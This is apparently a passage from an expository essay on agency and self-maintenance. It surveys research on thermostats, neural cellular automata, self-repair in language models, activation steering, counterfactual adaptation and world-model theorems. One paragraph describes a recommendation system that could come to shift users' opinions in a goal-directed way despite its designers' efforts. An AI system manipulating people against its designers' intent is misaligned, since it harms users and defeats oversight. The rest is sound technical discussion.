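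*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) examined how a grown pattern recovered from damage to small areas by comparing each cell with its average state over steps 200 to 1,000 of an undamaged run. Cells far from the damage also changed, some only after a delay, and then moved back toward their earlier course. Recovery depended on small fluctuations across most of the pattern.

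Regrowing erased cells looks more like healing than a marble's return does, but it is still recovery of state. Erasing cells leaves the rule intact because every surviving cell has a complete copy of it, and training has made the finished pattern an attractor. Regeneration also depends on how the network learned. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) had to adapt the training procedure to get robust regeneration, and it still became less reliable as the damage radius increased. Permanently altering the weights in one patch of cells would test structural recovery.

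*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) adds an explicit signal of damage. Its cells form three-dimensional shapes, and each cell learned to report whether its neighbours were intact and, if not, which of six directions the damage was in. The reports were more than 90% accurate for every type of shape tested, and the same system could guide regrowth from a few seed cells. The damage signal distinguishes this system from the marble, but a smoke detector also has a signal of this kind.

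### Compensation inside a language model

Disabling part of a language model tests its structure more directly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled individual attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that could teach a network to cope with missing parts by randomly switching parts off during training.

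*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied attention heads, the smaller units within these layers, in the model Pythia-1B. Using a million tokens of text, it replaced each head's normal output with that head's output on other text. As in Powers's test, it then compared the change in the model's score for a token with the change expected from the head's direct contribution alone. The model offset part of the lost contribution for many heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable effect usually remained.

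A fixed mechanism can produce this result. *The Hydra Effect* also found that some late layers lower the score of whichever token the model currently rates most likely. Suppose such a layer always cancels 40% of the increase from earlier layers. A head that contributes 1.0 then raises the final score by only 0.6, so removing it lowers the score by 0.6 instead of the expected 1.0. The model appears to have repaired 40% of the damage, although the late layer has followed the same rule throughout. Redundancy could also explain the result, if a second head carries the same information and has more effect when the first is missing. Neither explanation requires the network to detect a fault, and within a single pass no later layer can send a correction back to an earlier one.

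### Answers that return to the question

A language model does have a feedback loop over a longer answer, because it reads the words it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed this process. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability. At every token, they pushed the model's internal activity toward an unrelated concept, a technique called activation steering. They found these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features. They adjusted the strength of each push so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100.

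Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt at each explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right". In one case, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while pushing it toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, though the second attempt still included a stray reference to an optical law.

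Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. None of the 7,892 trials without steering had a restart, so the steering caused the restarts. The measure does not count recoveries that are not explicit in the model's output.

The model does not need to monitor its internal activity to restart its answer. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering made recovery harder.

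McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether recent on-topic text also explains how the model stays on topic after it recovers. For 447 successful recoveries, they scored three kinds of text produced under the same steering. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7. Text that followed an on-topic opening, written without steering and as long as the corrected passage, scored 30.4. The corrected passages scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement.

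The other half may be partly a selection effect. The corrected passages came only from episodes in which the model had improved, whereas the comparison continuations were not selected for success. Restarting each episode just after the words of correction and generating several new continuations would give a fairer comparison. Redundancy may also contribute, because steering changes how the network processes the original question but leaves its text in the context window.

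There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and shuffled answers. Setting these features to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery. But about half of the 26 were more active when the text was on topic, so the researchers do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

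It is also easy to make a model restart more often without improving its recovery. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever its answer went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the proportion of restarts that led to improvement stayed about the same. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

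## Adapting when actions have different effects

When a heated room drops to 16 °C, the thermostat's usual rule of turning the heater on still works. A harder test is to change what the heater does, so that the old rule makes things worse and only a different rule would help. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this kind of change to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, a property it calls counterfactual adaptation.

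The idea develops Dennett's suggestion that reasons move an agent to act. For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit. If the firm knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount.

### A mouse on slippery ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there:

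P(cheese, going right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the move changes its rule. The values also swap if the ice starts carrying the mouse the wrong way three times in four. The last column of the table shows a simpler device that always heads for the side where the cheese usually is.

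| Ice | Usual side of the cheese | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice | Simple device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (p = 0.75) | Right | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| Normal | Left | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left | Left |
| Reversed (p = 0.25) | Right | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left | Right |
| Reversed | Left | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right | Left |

If an experimenter changed the ice and the cheese together, even a perfectly informed mouse would not change its choice, because its original choice would be best again. A mild change would also leave its choice the same. If p fell only to 0.6, going right would still succeed with probability 0.58, compared with 0.42 for going left.

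### From experiments to decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues turn the example into a general procedure. They begin with a causal diagram of three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. They pair each with a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's usual location, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

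An experimenter can change an ordinary variable in a single trial, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left square. Changing a mechanism alters every trial, which gives the mouse a chance to respond. To do this, the experimenter would change the ice for a long run of trials, wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle and then record its choices.

The procedure varies one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed. If moving the cheese changes the policy, the procedure draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy. Two further experiments test why the policy changes. In the first, the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that wants the cheese then has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The simple device in the table still turns toward the usual side, so it was not responding to bring about the outcome. In the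 second, the experimenter feeds the mouse equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to getting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes both checks, so the procedure labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents choose the best policy after every change and that only decisions respond to changes in this way. If a mechanism that is not an agent also responded this way, the procedure would label its output a decision and the theorem would no longer apply, so the theorem cannot settle whether a simple device that passes the test is an agent. The procedure's results also depend on which variables the observer includes,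 and it treats a human and a robot as one agent if they share a goal.

A very simple device can pass both checks. It repeats its last choice if that choice got the cheese and otherwise switches sides, so it stores only one bit between trials, as much as the two-threshold thermostat does. In the original setting, it switches after 30% of its right choices and 70% of its left choices, so in the long run it chooses right on 70% of trials. If the cheese moves to the other side or the ice reverses the effect of its choices, this falls to 30%. If its choices stop affecting its position, it chooses each side half the time, wherever the cheese is. Its choice frequencies therefore change as both checks require, although it gets the cheese on only 58% of trials in the original setting, compared with 70% for a mouse that always picks the better side.

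### The reversed heater and its designers

Kenton and colleagues imagine a change that makes the heater cool the room, and the thermostat fails to adapt. In the room described earlier, heat loss lowers the temperature by 0.05 °C a minute and the heater adds 0.15 °C. If the heater removes 0.15 °C instead, the room cools by 0.2 °C a minute whenever the heater is on. The thermostat switches it on below 19 °C, and 20 minutes later the room is at 15 °C. The temperature never reaches 21 °C, so the heater never switches off.

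This version of the test is a little unfair, because nothing in the room can warm it. Even an ideal controller could only leave the heater off so that the room cools more slowly. A better test would be to cross the wires of a normal heater, so that the "off" signal starts it and the "on" signal stops it. The opposite rule would then work perfectly, but the thermostat keeps its old one. If it was signalling "on" when the wires were crossed, the room keeps cooling, and if it was signalling "off", the room overheats.

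Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, because the designers would probably have built the device differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process meets the criterion, but the frozen policy it produces generally does not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

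By the same reasoning, almost any well-made tool would count as an agent, as would any reflex that evolution would have shaped differently in another world. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. Both adapt, but on very different timescales. To find out whether a trained network is itself an agent, an experimenter has to change the effects of its actions after training is finished and let only the network respond, using whatever memory it has.

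The creation process still matters for predicting what a system will do. An earlier proposal was to train a recommendation system on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, to remove any incentive to shift people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past user data. If people's opinions started to respond differently to recommendations, the data, the predictions and eventually the trained policy would all change. By their criterion, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, despite its designers' attempt to prevent this.

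### A rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an improvement on compression accounts such as that of Orseau and colleagues. They describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. An account that considers only what a system actually does may wrongly class the rock as an agent because it is ideal for stopping the water, even though it would stay the same size in a wider pipe. They also object that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, so there is nothing to compress.

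The formulas used earlier for the thermostat show how strong the first objection is. Suppose the rock's action is its size, small or large, and an observer checks it ten times in a narrow pipe that a small rock blocks. If the observer already knows the goal, "block the pipe", then the agent description and a device that always gives the same output both have a likelihood of 1/11. The two likelihoods stay equal however many times the observer checks, and adding other candidate goals favours the device. The calculation therefore doesn't classify the rock as an agent, but it can't rule out that the rock is one.

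If the observer also checks ten times in a wider pipe that only a large rock would block, the small rock serves the goal on just ten of the 20 occasions. The device description then becomes 184,756 times as likely as the agent description. Compression can therefore give the right answer once the data include a change in what the action achieves. Kenton and colleagues mainly add the advice to make that change.

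### Controllers that discover the sign of their effect

Some control systems pass the reversed-heater test by design. Suppose the error y in a quantity changes according to

dy/dt = a·y + b·u,

where u is the controller's output and a and b are unknown numbers. The sign of b determines whether a positive output raises or lowers the quantity. With the wrong sign, a controller drives the error up instead of down. In 1983, Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could stabilise every system of this kind without knowing the sign. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983).

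Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a simple version of the solution:

u = N(k)·y, dk/dt = y², N(k) = k² cos k.

The stored number k can only grow, and it grows fastest when the error is large. As it grows, N(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size, so the controller pushes one way and then harder the other way. Once a push is strong enough and in the right direction, the error shrinks, k levels off and the controller keeps that setting.

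The proof is short. Combining the equations gives

y² = y₀² + 2b·∫N(κ)dκ + 2a·(k − k₀),

where y₀ and k₀ are the starting values and the integral runs from k₀ to k. Suppose k grew for ever. The average of N over that range would then swing arbitrarily far in both directions, so whichever sign b had, the right-hand side would eventually become negative. A square cannot be negative, so k has to stop growing, and it follows that the error goes to zero.

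In this example, a = 0, the initial error is 0.5 and k starts at zero. If b is −1, the error shrinks from the start, and k settles at about 0.77. If b is +1, the error first grows to about 1.09. The controller reverses its push when k passes π/2, and the error then falls to zero as k approaches 2.14. The two runs end with opposite policies, u ≈ 0.42y and u ≈ −2.4y, although the controller stores only one number and has no model of the system it controls.

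It can also recover if the sign changes while it is running, but the peak error grows with each reversal. In a test that continues the first of these runs, the sign is reversed three times, each time after the error has almost vanished, and the peak errors are about 0.8, 6.4 and 10.9. Brogliato (1992) describes the main drawback of such schemes as violent behaviour before the system settles. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a counterexample showing that existing versions of Nussbaum's method can fail when there are several variables or when the unknown effects keep changing.

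Ashby's homeostat passes a similar test, since it found new settings after the operator reversed one of its connections. Both machines could count as minimal agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, so anyone who finds that absurd needs to add a further condition.

Nussbaum's controller can't be excluded from Kagan and colleagues' third class just because the equations that update k never change, since the same reasoning would exclude brains. For tasks that repeat, Kenton and colleagues can naturally define the policy as the rule a system uses within one round, and adaptation as the effect of earlier rounds on that rule. Nussbaum's controller runs continuously rather than in rounds, so an observer has to decide to treat N(k) as the policy and k as the record of experience.

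### How the change reaches the system

The mouse adapts only if it finds out that the ice or the cheese has changed, either from repeated trials or because someone tells it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies systems that know what has changed and have to act well without further training. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients to find out what works, and has to reason from what the treatment does. Richens and Everitt note that knowing about the change can only make the task easier, since a system that copes without the information could ignore it.

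Telling a simple device that its actions now have different effects can make the task far too easy. Many household thermostats have a switch for heating and cooling, and they "adapt" to a reversed heater as soon as someone moves the switch, because the designer foresaw that one change and stored the response. The range of changes therefore matters as much as how the system learns of them.

| System | How the change reaches it | Changes it can handle |
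|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold thermostat | It has no means of detecting the change | None that require a new rule |
| Thermostat with a heating/cooling switch | Someone moves the switch | One reversal |
| Nussbaum's controller | The error grows | A new sign or strength of its effect |
| Doctor on a new ward | A colleague explains, or the notes show it | Many, including some that nobody listed in advance |

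Richens and Everitt set a very high standard. They require good decisions under every change in a large family that covers all the variables in the environment, and they prove that a system that meets this standard must have learned an approximate causal model. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose measuring adaptation by degree, recording how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes of environment and goal it can handle. By these measures, Nussbaum's controller is effective over a narrow range. If its output started to affect humidity instead of temperature, b would be zero and no value of k would help.

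### Frozen language models in altered worlds

Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy fails "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. Language models are a likely one, because the text they read can include reports of what their earlier actions achieved. MacDermott and colleagues note that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt. If each action counts as a round, a model has adapted when its later choices reflect the changed effects of its earlier ones, much as Nussbaum's controller adapts by storing k.

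*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) compared models with people on a task whose correct responses depend on a hidden context that switches without warning. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a switch. In many sessions, both people and models answered correctly after a single error, even for items they had not yet seen in the new context. The paper takes this as evidence that they updated their understanding of the whole task at once instead of relearning it item by item.

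The speed of recovery partly results from how the researchers sorted the sessions. They classed a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial after the first error, so those sessions had to show quick recovery. A simple device could recover just as fast by storing both sets of answers and swapping them after each error, because the old answers were nearly all wrong after a switch. Switching to a third context, with answers in neither set, would distinguish this device from a system that can work out new responses.

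Other models adapt less reliably. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, one of which was better for the first 50 trials and then stopped being better. Across 32 runs, Centaur's shift away from that option was weak and varied widely, and some runs showed no shift. The researchers had Centaur make its own choices because predicting people's choices is a poor test of adaptation, since even a model based on repetition did so reasonably well. If the better option always gave a reward and the other never did, the one-bit device that switches after each failure would adapt after one bad trial.

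Models do worse when the change conflicts with what they learned in training. *SciGame* (2026) asked nine language models to discover scientific laws, some real and some altered. Given four observations, the models solved an average of 58.6% of the real problems in the Historical group of tasks and none of the altered ones. In the Temporal group, they solved an average of 21.3% of the real problems and 8.9% of the altered ones. Letting the models interact adaptively instead of giving them fixed observations raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the altered Temporal problems from 9.7% to 16.7%, but lowered the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's from 8.3% to 1.4%.

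*SciGame* suggests that familiar laws may keep the models from accepting altered ones. Too little evidence could have much the same effect. A model that already knows a real law only needs to recognise it, and the paper notes that four observations are often too few to identify an altered law. Giving the models more observations would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also tests only whether a model can discover that a law has changed, which is the first half of counterfactual adaptation. A model could make that discovery and still act as before.

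Engineers can give an agent a procedure for learning what its actions do. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) had language-model agents explore a new environment and extract a description of how it responds. This procedure was critical in complex settings where the models' earlier knowledge failed. As with the assistants that kept notes on a simulated island, the system that adapts is the network together with the program around it.

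A language model might also change its behaviour because of the results it reads about, whether or not its own actions produced them. The experiment with the randomly placed mouse suggests a control. One copy of a model could receive the results of its own choices, while a second copy received the first copy's results regardless of what the second chose. If both copies shifted toward the same new choice at the same rate, the shift would not be evidence that the model was responding to the effects of its actions.

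Training partly determines how readily a frozen model changes course. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games by a player that weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. At first, the models switched strategy after a failure about as often as that player would. Further training that rewarded only successful outcomes made them more decisive, but where successful switches were rare, it strengthened their original expectation instead. Near the boundary between these two effects, a training run learned to switch either for every rule of the puzzle or for none. With four to eight times as much training, models learned a switch they had never learned with the original amount.

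## Models of the environment

A system needs a world model to predict what its actions will do instead of learning every change from its mistakes. A world model is internal structure from which the system, or someone studying it, could predict how actions affect the environment. Having a world model may not distinguish agents from controllers such as the two-threshold thermostat. The thermostat seems to have no such model, but several theorems appear to show that every successful controller has one. Whether the thermostat has one depends on how each theorem defines "model".

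### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that regulating a system requires modelling it. They hoped the result would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology", since a brain would have to model its surroundings to keep an organism alive.

In their setup, the system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

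H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, given by a function r = h(s).

An optimal regulator, which minimizes the entropy of outcomes, can mix responses in the same state only if they lead to the same outcome. If the outcomes differed, moving a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the distribution of outcomes more uneven, would lower the entropy. Keeping only one of the mixed responses in each state therefore leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the response a function of the state.

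A regulator might set a heater to high in cold weather, low in mild weather and off in warm weather. Conant and Ashby call this a model because the regulator's actions mirror the system's states, though most people would call it a list of three instructions. They also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense, an exception that their paper's title omits. One example is a heater that tosses a coin to choose between two identical elements. They describe such regulators as "unnecessarily complex".

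The function can even be constant. A reader's comment on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear the garbage sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the outcomes vary. One that does nothing gets garbage every time, which minimises the entropy of the outcomes and makes it a good regulator with a "model" of the city. Wentworth (2021) explains that the proof shows only that the simplest optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then acts on that reconstruction, not that any regulator actually reconstructs the state. Wentworth's modified theorem gives a condition under which a regulator must do so.

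Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a controller that removes all lasting error caused by a persistent disturbance must contain something that can generate the same kind of disturbance. Suppose a room loses 0.05 °C a minute, and a heater adds 0.05 °C a minute for each degree the room is below target. The room settles one degree below target, because only an error that large produces enough heat to offset the loss. If the controller also adds up its past errors and heats in proportion to the total, the error goes to zero and the total settles at the level that produces enough heat to offset the loss. With no error left to add, the total stays constant, so in this sense the controller contains a model of a constant disturbance.

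Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "internal model" so loosely that it covers systems that do not use one. For Thobani, a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The running total does guide the heater, but it is a prediction only in a loose sense.

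### Internal states as beliefs

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the intuition but redefine "model". They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as readings come in.

At each time step, the agent's internal state x determines its action, the environment moves from its state y to a new one and produces a sensor reading, and the reading updates x. An observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. A set R of pairs is forward-closed if every pair in R leads to a pair in R, so a system that starts in R never leaves. The agent is a good regulator if G contains at least one nonempty forward-closed set.

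The belief map assigns to each internal state the environment states that can accompany it:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These sets must also change as a reasonable person's beliefs would. Suppose a person knows only that the environment's state is in ψ(x), then takes the agent's action and sees the reading. The possible new states are those that some state in ψ(x) would have led to while producing that reading. The set for the agent's next internal state must include all of them, but it may include others because the definition allows forgetting.

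By the theorem, a set R is non-empty, forward-closed and inside G exactly when the beliefs read off from it update consistently, at least one of them is non-empty, and the belief for each x contains only environment states that count as success for that x. The proof is short because both conditions describe the same set. Every pair in R leads to another pair in R exactly when, for each x, every environment state compatible with x leads to one compatible with the next x. The result covers deterministic systems in discrete time and does not require the agent to be optimal or to see the whole environment.

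The two-threshold thermostat shows how little such a belief can contain. Suppose it reads the temperature once a minute in the same room as before. The temperature can then pass a threshold by up to a minute's warming (0.1 °C) or cooling (0.05 °C) before the switch responds. Let R contain every combination of switch position and temperature that can occur once the cycle has settled. The table compares the result with that for a thermostat with a single threshold at 20 °C.

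| Device | Temperatures compatible with "on" | Temperatures compatible with "off" |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 19 and 21 °C | 18.95 to 21.00 °C | 19.00 to 21.10 °C |
| Threshold at 20 °C | 19.95 to just under 20.00 °C | 20.00 to just under 20.10 °C |

For the two-threshold device, "on" and "off" are almost the same belief. "On" excludes only the tenth of a degree above 21 °C, and "off" excludes only a small range just below 19 °C. The simpler device has more precise beliefs, since its switch position shows which side of 20 °C the room is on. Hysteresis gives the thermostat a memory, but its state carries very little information about the current temperature. If the heater is on and the reading is 20.30 °C, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20.30 °C, whereas the thermostat still "believes" only that the temperature is somewhere between 18.95 and 21.00 °C.

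The beliefs also depend on the observer's choice of R. If R is the largest forward-closed set between 18.95 and 21.10 °C, the one-threshold device gets the same two beliefs as the other device, with no change to its wiring.

This model also does not explain how the thermostat recovers when a window is opened. A sudden reading of 16 °C is impossible according to the beliefs in the table, and the consistency condition does not restrict what the thermostat should believe afterwards, yet the thermostat still warms the room. To account for the window, an observer would have to add it to the environment and choose a wider R.

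### A doorstop and a detective

Virgo and colleagues accept that the model may be trivial, as it is for a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so always has the same "belief", that the environment is somewhere in R. If the environment were a whole building with complicated traffic through the door, the attributed model would be just as complicated, but nothing in it would depend on what the doorstop was doing. They contrast this with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's beliefs narrow with the evidence and determine where the detective looks next.

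Many systems fall between the two, and the two-threshold thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues would like a way to remove the trivial part of an interpretation, but they don't try to develop one.

In this sense, therefore, a system "has a model" if it can keep succeeding at the task the observer has in mind, given a suitable start. Having such a model does not show that anything inside the system predicts the effects of actions. It is also not evidence of agency, because the doorstop has a model too. Evidence that a system's belief sets narrow as readings arrive, and that its actions depend on this narrowing, would be more informative.

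### Recovering a world model from choices

An observer must already know the environment to work out the belief map. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead recover the environment from the agent's choices. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The environment is assumed to have finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent is assumed to see which state it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal along with the history so far and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen eventually and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step, or a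 choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be rational in any other sense, only competent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success of the best possible policy),

where δ is the maximum failure rate.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability p that pressing a stiff switch lights a lamp. The experimenter gives a robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action A and then see the lamp light at most k times in N presses, or start with action B and then see it light more than k times in N presses. The robot returns to the same starting state between presses. It can't pursue both options, so its first action shows which one it expects to be easier.

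The experimenter repeats the question for each value of k. If p is 0.3 and N is 10, the lamp lights at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, and switches to "at most k" at k = 3. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. A robot with δ = 0.5, which only has to do half as well as possible, might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

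Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal of ten presses has depth 21, so the bound for the half-competent robot is about 0.20. Long goals can make up for a high failure rate. A robot that did only a tenth as well as possible, but on goals of 10,000 presses, would still reveal p to within 0.015. For rare events the error can be large compared with p itself, so the agent doesn't have to know much about them.

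To perform optimally on goals that concern only the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely that is. If all actions had the same effects, for example, every choice would be optimal, whether the probability of reaching that state was 0.01 or 0.99. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing the choices of an agent that is optimal for all such goals does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

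The thermostat falls outside the theorem for a related reason. A household can choose a temperature on its dial, but its rule only determines whether to heat now, and no dial setting means "run the heater ten times and pass 20 °C at most three times". The theorem therefore separates general agents from simple controllers by their competence at many multi-step goals, and the world model follows from that competence. Nayebi's theorem on memory likewise shows that a system must carry certain information to succeed on a family of tasks. If a system has only one fixed goal, the experimenter has nothing to vary, however well the system pursues that goal.

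Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked because the average failure rate was low. The researchers had built the agents to plan with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not whether agents designed without one would develop it.

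The recovered model is also weaker than the causal model that Richens and Everitt derived from an agent's ability to adapt to changed environments. If two variables always change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually do not reveal which one affects the other. An agent could be excellent at achieving new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which variable affects the other.

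### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

With random policies, the experimenter looks at which first action is more probable. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two options would do at least half as well as possible while revealing nothing. The bound for N attempts becomes

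|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, with L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For p = 0.3, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Random choice can make the recovered model less accurate, but below that failure rate it can't prevent the model from being recovered.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only partial observations, even if every state looks identical. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the switch, press it and come back, as often as necessary, without ever knowing where it is. It can even achieve a goal without noticing. The only decision that takes intelligence is the first one, where the agent has to judge which option is more likely.

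If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looked alike could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice for agents that do not randomise. The experimenter can ask whether the agent would rather see the lamp light r times in a row or fail to light m times in a row, which amounts to comparing pʳ with (1 − p)ᵐ. If δ is below one half, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log N / N, faster than Richens and colleagues' general bound.

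These proofs also suggest a null model. A device could store the transition probabilities, compare two numbers to choose its first action and then move at random. It would pass all of these simpler tests and have a world model, as the theorem requires, but it would never plan a route or take into account how long anything took. A world model is therefore not enough for agency, even when it is accurate and affects what the system does.

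### Behaviour and internal structure

Richens and colleagues say that the agent in their theorem "contains" a world model in the sense that the transition probabilities can be worked out from its policy. They stress that this does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. For the lamp with ten presses, a list of ten answers would be enough: "more than k" for k from 0 to 2, and "at most k" for k from 3 to 9. The probability of 0.3 can be read from the point where the answers change, but the device does not calculate with it.

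The agent-like structure problem is the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies what Scott Garrabrant calls "agent-like architecture". *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) treats this architecture as consisting of a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those actions.

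The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table can copy any agent's behaviour over a limited time without containing a model or plan, but it would be impractically large. A controller that distinguished 100 temperatures and took a reading every minute would need 10¹²⁰ rows for the last minute of its first hour.

Altair suggests excluding tables by limiting the program's length, or by testing systems in a wider range of environments, for which a table would not have enough rows. Altair hopes for a theorem that takes a program's length, running time and performance and gives the least agent-like structure it could have, but says there is not yet even a conjecture because nobody has defined the main terms precisely enough. A length limit that is too strict would exclude agents as well as tables.

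*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out what knowing the length can establish. No finite number of tests can exclude a table by behaviour alone, but a table has to grow with the number of answers it stores. If D tests have inputs and outputs that are all different, even the most compact table needs at least

2D · log₂(2D) bits.

A one-million-bit program that gave about 31,400 such answers correctly could not be a table. For a frozen network with a billion 16-bit weights, the number is about 275 million, which is a lot of testing but far less than 10¹²⁰.

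Ruling out a pure lookup table still leaves many possible designs. A program could reduce its input to a few cases and then look up the answer, as the two-threshold thermostat does with its reading and switch position. An agent also does not have to keep its model separate from its planner. It could improve a plan in small steps, checking each step against a different guess about the world, and end up with the same actions as an agent that keeps the two separate. It would never store a single best model, so an engineer who searched its memory for a world model might not find one.

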